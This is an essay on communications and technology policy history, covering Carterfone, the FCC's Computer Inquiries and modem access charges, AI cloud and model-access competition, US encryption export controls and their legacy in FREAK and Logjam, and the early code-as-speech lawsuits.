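Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' new patents cited the 7,820 that Bell had to license for free. In the first five years, such citations rose by 17 per cent. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the gain. Their citations rose by 32 per cent, while those from large, old companies rose by about 6 per cent. In the version published in 2020, the researchers compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other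 owners and again found a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications. The likely reason is that Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so an inventor who used Bell's technology still had no way to sell a telephone.

### Carterfone and the right to attach a modem

AT&T enforced that refusal through its tariff, the published list of prices and conditions it filed with the FCC. The tariff banned customers from attaching any device "not furnished by the telephone company". In 1956 a federal appeals court had ruled against AT&T over the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece to keep conversations private, but AT&T changed the tariff so little that most other devices remained forbidden.

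Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold about 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966. When an operator laid a telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle, the device relayed the caller's voice to someone on a two-way radio. When telephone companies warned their customers not to use it, Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the judge sent the question of the tariff to the FCC. AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part of it, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete.

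In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC rejected both arguments. It found that the Carterfone did no harm and that the tariff was unlawful because it "prohibits the use of harmless as well as harmful devices". It struck down the whole ban so that other inventors would not each have to bring a separate case. Telephone companies could still block devices that caused actual harm, and could propose reasonable technical standards.

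AT&T used that exception to write new tariffs that let customers attach other companies' equipment only through a protective unit rented from the telephone company. In 1975 the FCC replaced this arrangement with its Part 68 rules, under which a manufacturer could register a device that met published technical limits and then sell it to anyone. The rules mattered most for modems, which turn a computer's data into tones that a telephone line can carry, because customers could now plug them straight into the wall.

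Part 68 doesn't quite fit the account of an unregulated internet, because it required a form of approval before launch: a company had to get a modem tested and registered before selling it. But the test covered only harm to the network, not whether the product was useful or competed with one of AT&T's.

### Basic and enhanced services

By the mid-1960s, companies were selling time on large computers to customers who connected by telephone line. In 1966 the FCC opened an inquiry, later known as Computer I, into how much of this business it should regulate. *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999), an FCC staff paper, recounts that the commission decided in 1971 to leave data processing unregulated because the market was competitive and easy to enter. It did restrict telephone companies that wanted to join the market, since they could overcharge rivals for lines or use telephone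 revenue to undercut them. They had to run any data business as a separate company and treat its competitors equally.

*The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon 2003) explains that in Computer I, the FCC tried to distinguish computers that ran the network from computers that people used over it. That line blurred as computers took on both jobs, so in Computer II, decided in 1980, the FCC classified services instead. A "basic" service was pure transmission of information. An "enhanced" service used computers to act on the customer's information, supply different information, or let the customer interact with stored information. For example, a telephone call to a voicemail system is a basic service, while the mailbox is an enhanced service.

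A customer's call to an internet provider was a basic service, so the telephone company had to carry it on its regulated terms. The provider's own service was enhanced, so the provider needed no carrier's licence and filed no prices with the FCC, and states could not regulate it as a carrier. Large telephone companies could compete with it only through a separate subsidiary. Computer III, from 1986, replaced the subsidiary requirement with accounting rules and a duty to offer rivals individual pieces of the network, but it kept the distinction between basic and enhanced services.

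### The fight over access charges

Another antitrust settlement broke up AT&T in 1984, making its local telephone companies independent. Until then, long-distance revenue had helped keep local service cheap. To replace that subsidy, the FCC made long-distance companies pay local ones an access charge for every minute of an interstate call. Its first plan, in 1983, would also have charged enhanced service providers, because many of their users' calls connected to computers in other states. The commission then exempted them to spare a young industry a sudden jump in costs, so they kept paying ordinary business rates for their lines.

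The exemption was supposed to be temporary, and in June 1987 the FCC proposed to end it in January 1988. Ruth Milkman, an FCC lawyer, made a reasonable case for the change in Magid's column *PC Access Charge Would Hurt Data Services*. She argued that long-distance callers were subsidising computer users and that everyone who used local lines should help to pay for them. New York's attorney general and the National Consumers League agreed. But Milkman conceded that the change would hardly affect long-distance prices. Telenet, a data network that would have had to pay, estimated that they might fall by half of one per cent or less.

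Computer users called the proposal the "modem tax", and thousands wrote to protest. Telenet sent customers sample letters and the addresses of members of Congress. Libraries, churches and Merit, which would soon run the NSFNET backbone, filed formal comments. An FCC spokeswoman quoted in Tedium (2023) later blamed the proposal's failure on a lack of support from the telephone companies. But the FCC's order, *Amendments of Part 69* (1988), shows that most of the regional Bell companies supported the change, though few supporters wanted it to take effect immediately.

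The FCC dropped the plan in the spring of 1988 without endorsing the exemption in principle. It said the timing was wrong, because Computer III was still changing the terms on which providers could use the network and a court had just allowed the Bell companies into parts of the information business. It reserved the right to return to the subject. When it did, in 1997, millions of people had internet accounts, and the FCC kept the exemption.

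### What an hour online would have cost

According to Telenet's figures, which Petersen (1987) reposted to mailing lists in *Pc Pursuit kit for replying to FCC modem fees docket*, the charge would have come to 7.45 cents a minute, or $4.47 an hour. This included an average of 3.12 cents a minute for the use of local equipment and 4.33 cents that was mainly a subsidy for local service. Telenet put the total at about 15 times the cost of the ordinary business line it would replace, so the same hour on such a line cost roughly 30 cents.

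*The FCC, Rate Increases and Decreases and Swapping Graphics* (Pearlman, 1987) lists that winter's prices for two of the main online services, excluding any separate communications surcharges. The table adds the full $4.47 to each price.

| Service | Hourly price in 1987 | With access charge | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEnie, evenings and weekends | $5.00 | $9.47 | 89% |
| CompuServe, slow modem | $6.00 | $10.47 | 75% |
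| CompuServe, faster modem | $12.50 | $16.97 | 36% |
| GEnie, business hours | $35.00 | $39.47 | 13% |

Someone who spent ten evening hours a month on GEnie would have paid $94.70 instead of $50. The charge had no evening discount, so it would have fallen hardest on home users. These are upper estimates, since Telenet was campaigning against the charge, a CompuServe spokesman expected an increase of only about $2 an hour, and local exchanges that had not yet upgraded for long-distance competition charged 55 per cent less.

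The exemption mattered even more a decade later, when providers sold unlimited access for about $20 a month. At the 1987 rate, a household online for 30 hours a month would have incurred $134 in access charges. The charges fell during the 1990s, but even two cents a minute would have added $36 a month and made flat pricing very hard to sustain.

### Rules for carriers or restraint towards everyone else

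Some writers draw nearly the opposite lesson from these events and argue that the FCC helped most by leaving data companies alone. Oxman called the FCC's policy "unregulation" and credited the internet's growth chiefly to market forces, though he also gave weight to the openness of the telephone network. The Cato Institute described more than 30 years of "aggressive 'unregulation'" before the FCC changed course in 2015. Ehrlich (2014), in *A Brief History of Internet Regulation*, dismissed common-carrier rules for the internet as "vestiges of long-outmoded ways of thinking" from the age of the AT&T monopoly.

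The FCC's restraint towards data companies was clearly valuable, because a rule that made every online service file its prices in Washington would have kept out many of the roughly 6,000 internet providers that Oxman counted in 1999. But that restraint would have achieved little by itself. It was AT&T, not a government agency, that had banned the Carterfone, and if the FCC had not intervened, AT&T would have gone on deciding what people could attach to its lines. Even the access charge exemption, which internet providers experienced as restraint, limited what local telephone companies could charge.

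British internet providers could also sell access for a flat monthly fee, but their customers paid the telephone company by the minute for the local call, and the providers paid far more than American ones for leased lines. Oxman argued that these prices explained much of Europe's lower internet use. American providers took in over $15 billion in 1998, compared with $4 billion for all of Europe. Differences in income, language and computer ownership must explain some of that gap, but this rough comparison suggests that the telephone company's terms mattered as well as the providers' freedom.

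The carrier rules had drawbacks too. Voicemail reached American homes years late, partly because Computer II kept AT&T from building it into the telephone network. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated in 1997 that voicemail was worth more than a billion dollars a year to consumers. Cable television companies also built fast internet connections without any duty to share them, and the number of cable modems nearly doubled, to almost a million, in the first half of 1999.

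Cable's success helped to end the old arrangement. In 2002 the FCC classified cable internet access as an information service, the category that had replaced enhanced services, even though the cable company also owned the wire. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2005, and the FCC then stopped requiring telephone companies to sell their broadband lines to independent providers. Most of those providers lost their route to customers, and many households could choose only between one telephone company and one cable company. The FCC restored carrier status for broadband in 2015, dropped it in 2017 and restored it again in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck down the 2024 rule in January 2025. Broadband kept improving under both sets of rules, which weakens the more dramatic predictions on each side.

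### Chips, cloud computing and models

A start-up that builds an AI product depends on suppliers much as an internet provider depended on the telephone company. It needs chips, most of which Nvidia designs, or cloud computing, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate. It often also needs hosted access to a leading model, whose developer may sell a competing product.

In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in return for shares of revenue, some consultation or control rights, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the money on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, limit other companies' access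 to computing power, and give the cloud companies confidential information about their rivals' models. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, dissented from part of the report. Some of the partnerships have since become less close. OpenAI, which once depended on Microsoft's cloud, signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's in November 2025.

AI developers have already cut off customers for competitive reasons. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to send users to other suppliers or ask them to bring their own Claude accounts. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken terms that bar customers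 from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

Legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed treating parts of this supply chain more like telephone networks. Cloud companies and developers of leading models would have to serve customers on equal terms, and the law could separate infrastructure companies from businesses that compete with their customers. The FCC imposed similar requirements on AT&T in Computer II.

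Critics object that forced sharing weakens the incentive to invest, a concern the Supreme Court raised in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a telephone case. They also point out that AT&T was a monopoly, while several companies sell leading AI models and others publish weights that anyone can run. Enforcement would also be harder than it was for telephone lines. A minute on a line was a standard product, but access to a model varies in speed, usage limits and safety filters, and developers replace their models every few months. These objections seem strong against a general duty on model developers to share access. They have less force against a duty to give customers reasonable notice before cutting them off, or against rules for cloud companies, whose customers find it harder to switch providers.

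Governments have done more about this in Europe than in the United States. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to check whether its earlier investigations had burdened AI innovation, though the agency continued an inquiry into Microsoft's cloud and AI business. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers switch providers and bans switching fees from January 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under its rules for dominant platforms.

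The closest parallel to Carterfone is the Italian competition authority's order in December 2025 that Meta suspend its ban on rival AI chatbots in WhatsApp's service for businesses. The European Commission also opened its own case. Meta then offered to let rivals back in across Europe for a fee, and the dispute shifted from whether they could connect to how much they should pay, as had happened with access charges.

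All these measures concern competition. The FCC asked whether a device would harm the telephone network, and never had to consider whether a customer might use the network to design a weapon. Equal access could make dangerous capabilities harder to control, because offering a risky model only to vetted users is a form of discrimination. A non-discrimination rule for models would therefore need a safety exception, and regulators would have to stop developers from using that exception against competitors, as AT&T had used its protective units.

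## Encryption export controls, 1976 to 2000

While the FCC was making it easier to attach new devices to the telephone network, the State Department required a license to export almost anything that could keep messages on that network secret. Until the end of 1996, American law classified most encryption software as a munition, along with artillery. Congress never restricted the use of encryption inside the United States, but the export rules weakened encryption there too, because companies did not want to make separate products for American and foreign customers.

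### From military secret to civilian product

After the Second World War nearly all the buyers of good encryption were governments, so the State Department listed it as a munition and few people minded. In *Details of the regulations*, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein traces the legal authority for the listing through statutes from the Neutrality Act of 1935 to the Arms Export Control Act of 1976.

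By 1976 civilians had begun to take an interest in cryptography. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the first public-key method, which let people communicate secretly without already sharing a key. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher developed at IBM, for its sensitive but unclassified data. Banks and other companies also used it.

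The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, first tried to restrict cryptography research. In 1975 it tried to stop other agencies from funding such work. It later hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but in 1981 the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their papers. Diffie and Susan Landau argue in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that officials then realised they could still control what companies sold. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from looser rules, yet they credit the controls with more success than most critics do.

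### How the licences worked

The State and Commerce Departments licensed exports under different rules. The State Department handled munitions and required a separate licence for each sale, naming the product and the customer. The Commerce Department handled "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and often allowed exports of whole classes of product to whole groups of countries. The State Department's rules came close to a ban for ordinary software companies. A licence took weeks or months, longer than many buyers would wait, and a company that sold through distributors often could not name its final customers.

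The State Department relied almost entirely on the NSA to decide which encryption products needed a licence and which applications to approve, according to *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, a 1996 article by Altman and McGlone, two lawyers who advised exporters. The NSA wanted to read what it intercepted, and export licensing was its only effective way to limit the strength of encryption abroad. The State Department did move some products to the Commerce Department's easier rules, including those for cash machines, password protection and pay television. These exceptions depended on the encryption's purpose, so a cash machine could use a cipher that an email program could not.

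The law also defined "export" broadly. An engineer might have exported a program by flying abroad with it on a floppy disk, or exported controlled technology by explaining it to a foreign colleague in an American office, even if the colleague had a work visa. Lawyers call the second case a deemed export. *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* (Denning and Baugh, 1999) explains that the Commerce Department used a similar definition when it took over most encryption licensing.

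According to *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000), the Commerce Department's version of the export rules let developers post most free software online for the whole world, but not encryption software. The rules also covered technical help that Americans gave to foreign developers, and foreign products that contained American encryption code. Even a program with no encryption in it counted as an encryption product if it had a socket designed for someone else's encryption module. Programmers called this "crypto with a hole". The rules therefore covered goods, software, know-how and personal assistance, but not printed books and magazines.

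### The 40-bit deal and the arithmetic of keys

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to speed up the required export review for products that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. Key length thus became the main test of what a company could sell abroad.

Diffie and Landau doubt that 40-bit keys satisfied either side. A personal computer of 1992 could try every 40-bit key in about a month, so such keys could not protect personnel records or plans for a new product. The NSA also had reason to dislike weak encryption if many people used it. Its interception equipment had a fraction of a second to select messages worth recording, and could not easily do so when they were encrypted. If a few per cent of the world's traffic had used even 40-bit keys, the agency would have had to store far more than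 it could sort.

The time needed to try every key is the number of possible keys divided by the number a machine can test each second. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the civil-liberties group that Barlow had co-founded, built a machine to show how short that time had become for DES. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), it contained about 1,500 custom chips, took fewer than ten part-time people to build and cost about $210,000. In July 1998 it won a public contest by finding a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after testing an average of 88.8 billion keys a second and trying just under a quarter of the possible keys.

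The table rounds that speed to 90 billion keys a second. A machine built for another cipher would run at a somewhat different speed, but the ratios between rows would be the same. On average a search succeeds halfway through, so the expected times are half those shown.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all of them at 90 billion a second | Time on a machine a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
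| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | 12 millionths of a second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days | 0.8 seconds |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years | 3.4 minutes |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 426,000 years | 155 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years | 120 trillion years |

If the computing speed that a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months, as it roughly did in the 1990s, a million-fold improvement takes about 30 years. An 80-bit key is therefore safe for decades, and a 128-bit key is out of reach for any search of this kind. A longer key adds almost no burden for the user, so a limit on key length leaves customers with much weaker protection and saves them almost nothing.

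### PGP and the printed book

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It used much longer keys than the export rules allowed, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Volunteers in the Netherlands and New Zealand helped release the next major version in 1992. That version used a 128-bit cipher from Switzerland, so Americans had to import the best version of the program.

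A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why. Diffie and Landau suggest that they may have dropped it because MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily turn back into a computer file. The government did not challenge the book, presumably because the First Amendment clearly protects what publishers print.

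As a result, a person could mail a printed program to Paris but needed a licence to send the same text on a disk, an odd distinction that Commerce later wrote into its rules. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt a newer version of PGP by scanning thousands of printed pages, without breaking American law. EFF also published the chip designs and software listings for its DES machine as a book so that foreign researchers could build their own, but it warned that the export rules might stop it from letting them use the original.

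### Why Americans got weaker products too

The government had leverage over American companies because they needed foreign customers. Diffie and Landau estimate that the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could have built a strong version for Americans and a weak one for export, but two versions cost more to make and support, and they still had to work with each other. Foreign customers would also have known they were getting the weaker one. Engineers could not easily add encryption at the end, because it works well only when designed into a product from the start. Most buyers in the 1990s did not demand strong security, so many companies made one product that met the export limit.

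Netscape, whose browser most early web users had, made an American edition with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. Many Americans ended up with the weaker one because downloading the stronger one meant proving where they lived. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message encrypted with the international edition, using about 120 workstations and a couple of larger computers.

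This leverage depended on American companies' dominance of the world software market. The controls tended to erode that dominance, because foreign competitors could make the sales that American companies were barred from making.

### The 1996 offer and the 56-bit retreat

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the policy. The council appointed 16 experts under Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, and 13 of them received security clearances to examine the government's secret evidence. This access mattered because officials often told critics that they would think differently if they knew what the NSA knew. Many critics expected a panel with so many former officials to support the controls, but its report, published in May 1996, concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the drawbacks. It recommended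 letting companies export DES products easily and relaxing the controls step by step without abolishing them, and it questioned the administration's push for key escrow.

In October 1996 the Clinton administration announced that control over most encryption exports would move from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and the change took effect that December. For two years from January 1997, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery for the authorities. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. The NSA kept its say in licensing, and the Justice Department and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) gained one, so export controls meant to protect foreign intelligence gathering now also served domestic law enforcement.

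Some large companies, including IBM, Apple and Hewlett-Packard, formed a coalition to develop key recovery products. A business might well want to recover its own files if an employee lost the key, but it was much harder to see why a French company would buy software that gave American officials a way to get its keys. Makers of voice equipment said they had no interest. Altman and McGlone asked whether Microsoft and Netscape would have to keep track of a key for every message on the internet.

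Officials also had to argue that 56-bit encryption was strong enough for businesses but too strong for the police to break. In June 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, and the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, told a House committee that the government could not break strong encryption by brute force. Freeh asked how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need to break one message, and Crowell answered, "64 bits, 7,000 years." A Justice Department official told the Senate in March 1998 that breaking one 56-bit message had taken 14,000 computers more than four months.

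Crowell's figure may have been reasonable for a general-purpose supercomputer, but a codebreaker would not use one. At EFF's prices, $3 million would have bought 14 of its machines, which together could try every 64-bit key in under six months. The cryptographer Michael Wiener had already published a design for a million-dollar DES machine in 1993. EFF said it built one because papers and press releases had failed to persuade Congress. A news page from O'Reilly, which published the EFF machine's design, quotes the project's leader, John Gilmore, as predicting that a teenager might build one for a science fair within five years.

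In September 1998, two months after EFF's machine broke a 56-bit message, the administration let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. Diffie and Landau call the change "too little, too late", because customers worldwide had by then come to expect 128 bits. According to EFF's *Cracking DES*, the machine and nearly 100,000 volunteers' computers broke another 56-bit message in January 1999, in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

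### What foreigners could buy elsewhere

Munitions law let officials block a sale they thought unwise without considering whether the restriction would work, even when the customer could buy an equivalent product from a Swiss or Israeli company the next day. The Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods normally took foreign availability into account, but when President Clinton moved encryption to Commerce, his executive order exempted it from that test. The order's stated rationale was that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed or seemed to exist.

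A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 supported that argument. It found that American software still dominated the world market, that customers had no good way to tell how strong a product was, and that some foreign products were weaker than their labels claimed. But it also found that customers sometimes chose those products over American ones because of the label alone, and that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving their security.

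By 1999 foreign competition was harder to dismiss. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain made 139 of them and Germany 104. At least 167, or about one in five, used ciphers stronger than DES and so clearly exceeded what American companies could freely export. The researchers judged the foreign products comparable in quality to American ones on average.

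Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, helped pay for this survey, and two of the researchers worked for Network Associates, the company that then owned PGP. The survey also counted products without measuring sales, and a product that nobody buys is weak evidence of competition. Still, it names the products, and a buyer who wanted strong encryption needed only one good product.

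The clearest case of lost business was Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Hoffman and colleagues reprint an advisory panel's finding that Brokat grew in four years from almost nothing to 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than 10 per cent of its revenue, so the export rules had also helped it sell many other things. Brokat became insolvent in 2001 after the dot-com crash, which had little to do with the rules.

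### Why the policy ended

Free software did the most to make the rules unworkable. Officials had designed them for a finished product from an identifiable company that they could punish. By the late 1990s, programmers in many countries were writing important programs together and posting the source code for anyone to take. If an American group published an operating system without encryption, foreigners could add encryption and share the result. Eric Young in Australia wrote much of the code that became OpenSSL, which many web servers later used. EFF's machine also relied on one of his libraries.

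Internet commerce brought banks, retailers and software companies into a dispute that had mostly involved cryptographers. Their allies in Congress introduced three bills to loosen the rules in 1996. None had enough votes to survive a presidential veto, but support grew. *Encryption Export Controls*, a Congressional Research Service report, says that in 1999 the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act cleared all five House committees with jurisdiction over it, while the Senate Commerce Committee approved a separate bill. On 16 September 1999, before SAFE reached a vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would rewrite the rules itself. This let the administration keep the power to change them again, which a statute would have taken away. Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

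The controls had lost support inside the government too. Diffie and Landau argue that officials hurt their own cause by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, because this turned a debate about spying on foreign governments into one about the needs of the police. The proposals that followed suited police with court orders better than they suited the NSA, which wanted to sift through the world's communications, and the agency grew less eager to defend them. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies had no reason to make the secure products the military needed.

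The United States' last hope was to persuade other countries to adopt similar limits. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to exempt mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, implying controls on anything stronger. Each country applied the agreement as it chose, and European governments soon lost interest in helping. A 1999 report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, an American-led system for intercepting satellite and other commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that the United States wanted weak encryption abroad so that it could spy on their companies. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by an international coalition of civil-liberties groups, found that few countries restricted the use of encryption at home and that most were relaxing their policies.

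The new American rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export "retail" products of any key length after a single government review, which was supposed to take no more than 30 days. Publishers of free source code only had to notify the government when they posted it. The Commerce Department kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment for large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets. In June the European Union dropped most controls on encryption trade among its members and ten other countries, including the United States, and in July the Clinton administration matched it.

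Some export controls remained. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) still described reviews before sale, reports after export, and licences for exporting strong encryption to foreign governments and armies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but he found no support in the Bush administration or Congress and dropped the idea within weeks.

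### Forty years out of fifty

Diffie and Landau conclude that the controls prevented the widespread use of encryption for forty of their fifty years, and failed only when computers and networks created a mass demand for it in the 1990s. Others think the controls never worked. After 1977, anyone abroad could write a DES program from the published specification. By December 1997, an industry survey had found DES in 281 foreign products. The governments the NSA most wanted to spy on, such as the Soviet Union's, made their own codes, and smaller countries could buy encryption machines from Switzerland.

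In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, the main Swiss manufacturer of encryption machines, and for decades it sold rigged machines to governments around the world. American ownership of this supplier helps explain why the export controls lasted so long even though foreign governments could buy encryption elsewhere, and the covert operation therefore deserves some of the credit for those forty years.

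A bigger weakness of the forty-year claim is that few civilians wanted encryption for most of the period. It was expensive, awkward and of little use until many others had it too. Diffie and Landau themselves list these obstacles before they get to politics. Most companies were slow to adopt strong encryption even after 2000, when they were free to use it. Facebook had half a billion users by 2010 and still did not encrypt most of their connections. If encryption spread that slowly without the controls, the controls cannot be the only reason it was missing before.

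The best evidence that export controls had an effect comes from the 1990s, when there was demand for encryption. For most of the decade, the controls kept encryption weak in popular browsers, email programs and office software, both in the United States and abroad. They delayed strong encryption in mass-market products by perhaps five to eight years, but did not stop determined users, who had PGP. The amount of intelligence gained from the delay is still secret, so outsiders can't judge whether it justified the burden on everyone else.

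### The weak modes that stayed behind

Part of that burden became apparent fifteen years after the rules changed. In the 1990s, engineers had built deliberately weak "export" modes into SSL, the protocol that protects web connections, so that American software could legally connect with foreign customers. They kept those modes in its successor, TLS, in 1999. The modes limited public keys to 512 bits. A public key of that length protects less than an ordinary 64-bit key, because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts against a public key instead of trying every possibility.

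In *A Messy State of the Union* (2015), Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues disclosed a flaw called FREAK that made these modes dangerous again. Most people had assumed the modes no longer mattered, since modern browsers never asked for them. But an attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening request so that it asked for export encryption. A server that still supported the old mode would reply with a 512-bit key, and because of a programming error, many browsers accepted this key without having asked for it. The attacker could then work out the matching secret key, impersonate the site and read or change everything that followed.

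When researchers announced the FREAK attack on 3 March 2015, 36.7 per cent of the roughly 14 million servers with browser-trusted certificates still supported the export mode, according to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016). The share fell to 6.5 per cent within a week and was 1.8 per cent a year later. Breaking one key cost about $100 in rented computing, and many servers reused the same key for long periods. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Attack of the week* (2015) that many of the vulnerable sites belonged to content delivery networks, which serve pages for other companies. Slides from OSSIR (2015), a French security group, list the NSA's website among the vulnerable sites.

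Logjam came two months after FREAK and exploited the protocol's design, so it did not need a faulty browser. It attacked Diffie-Hellman, the method of agreeing on keys that had started civilian public-key cryptography in 1976. The server's signature on its half of the exchange did not cover whether the exchange was in export mode or normal mode, so an attacker could pass off a weak exchange as a strong one. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019, updated from their 2015 paper) found that, among the million most popular sites, 8.4 per cent of those offering secure connections were open to the attack. Nearly all of these relied on one of two 512-bit numbers. After a week of preliminary calculations for each number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

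These figures overstate the danger to an ordinary user. An eavesdropper could exploit the export mode on only 118 of the popular sites, and for the rest had to interfere with the connection as it happened. Threatpost, a security news site, thought only advanced attackers were likely to manage this. The weak modes would never have existed without the export rules, but they also survived because many engineers and website owners did not switch them off in the 15 years they had to do so. Adrian and colleagues point out that officials chose key sizes they thought only the NSA could break, and that two decades of better algorithms and faster computers put those keys within reach of a university laboratory.

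### Whether the end was a victory for privacy

*AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (Whittaker, 2024), a conference speech by Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, disputes most histories' treatment of January 2000 as a victory for privacy. Whittaker agrees that freeing encryption was good, but says that its legacy was to "trade privacy for encryption". Companies got the strong encryption they needed for online payments and quickly used it there, but they did not build PGP into ordinary email, where it would have stopped them from reading messages. Meanwhile, the 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce encouraged advertising as a way to pay for the web and put no limits on the data that companies could collect about people. Whittaker argues that this also suited the government, which could ask companies for the data they held. She describes a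 Nebraska mother who went to prison after Facebook gave police unencrypted messages about her daughter's abortion.

Whittaker partly blames the activists of the 1990s for treating the government as the only threat and trusting the market. Bernstein, who had sued the government for the right to publish his encryption code, replied later in 2024, asking how keeping the controls would have prevented any of this. Whittaker had said that online commerce could not have grown as it did without strong encryption, but Amazon's revenue rose from $16 million in 1996 to $1.6 billion in 1999, while the controls were in force and about 95 per cent of secure web connections used 512-bit keys. Credit bureaus and marketing firms were already compiling files on Americans in the 1960s, and telegraph companies had secretly given the NSA copies of millions of telegrams. Bernstein also denied that the activists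 had trusted companies, quoting a 1993 manifesto that warned against relying on governments or corporations to protect privacy.

Bernstein's account of the causes is more convincing than Whittaker's. Whittaker does not explain how stronger keys produced more surveillance, and her account is hard to reconcile with the fact that online shopping and data collection both grew under the old rules. She is more persuasive about what the change left undone. The new rules allowed companies to encrypt people's messages but did not require it, and a company that earned money from reading them had a reason not to. Facebook did not make end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading a message, the default for personal chats in Messenger until December 2023.

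## Encryption code and free speech in court

Bernstein's suit was one of three that challenged the encryption export rules under the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government. Philip Karn, an engineer, and Peter Junger, a law professor, brought the others. The judges' decisions were much narrower than the ruling many people remember, that code is speech and so the government cannot stop anyone from publishing it. Some people now say the same of AI models.

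All three cases concerned source code, the text a programmer writes in a language such as C. A program called a compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In *Encryption Source Code and the First Amendment*, Post (2000) separates two questions. A judge first asks whether the First Amendment covers an activity, meaning that any rule against it has to pass a constitutional test. If it does, the judge then asks whether the rule fails that test. The slogan "code is speech" blurs the two questions because it answers only the first.

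### A book and a disk

Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* included printed source code for several ciphers. In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export the book, and within three weeks it told him he did not. He then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. The department classified the disk as a munition, and he lost two appeals, the second in June 1995.

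Karn sued, and in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him on every point. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the department put on the munitions list. On the free speech claim, Richey assumed that the First Amendment covered the code and upheld the rule anyway. Officials controlled the disk because encryption helped foreign targets hide their messages, not because of any idea in it, so the rule was content-neutral. Courts uphold such a rule if it serves an important government interest and restricts speech no more than that interest requires, a test the Supreme Court set in 1968 when it upheld a ban on burning draft cards.

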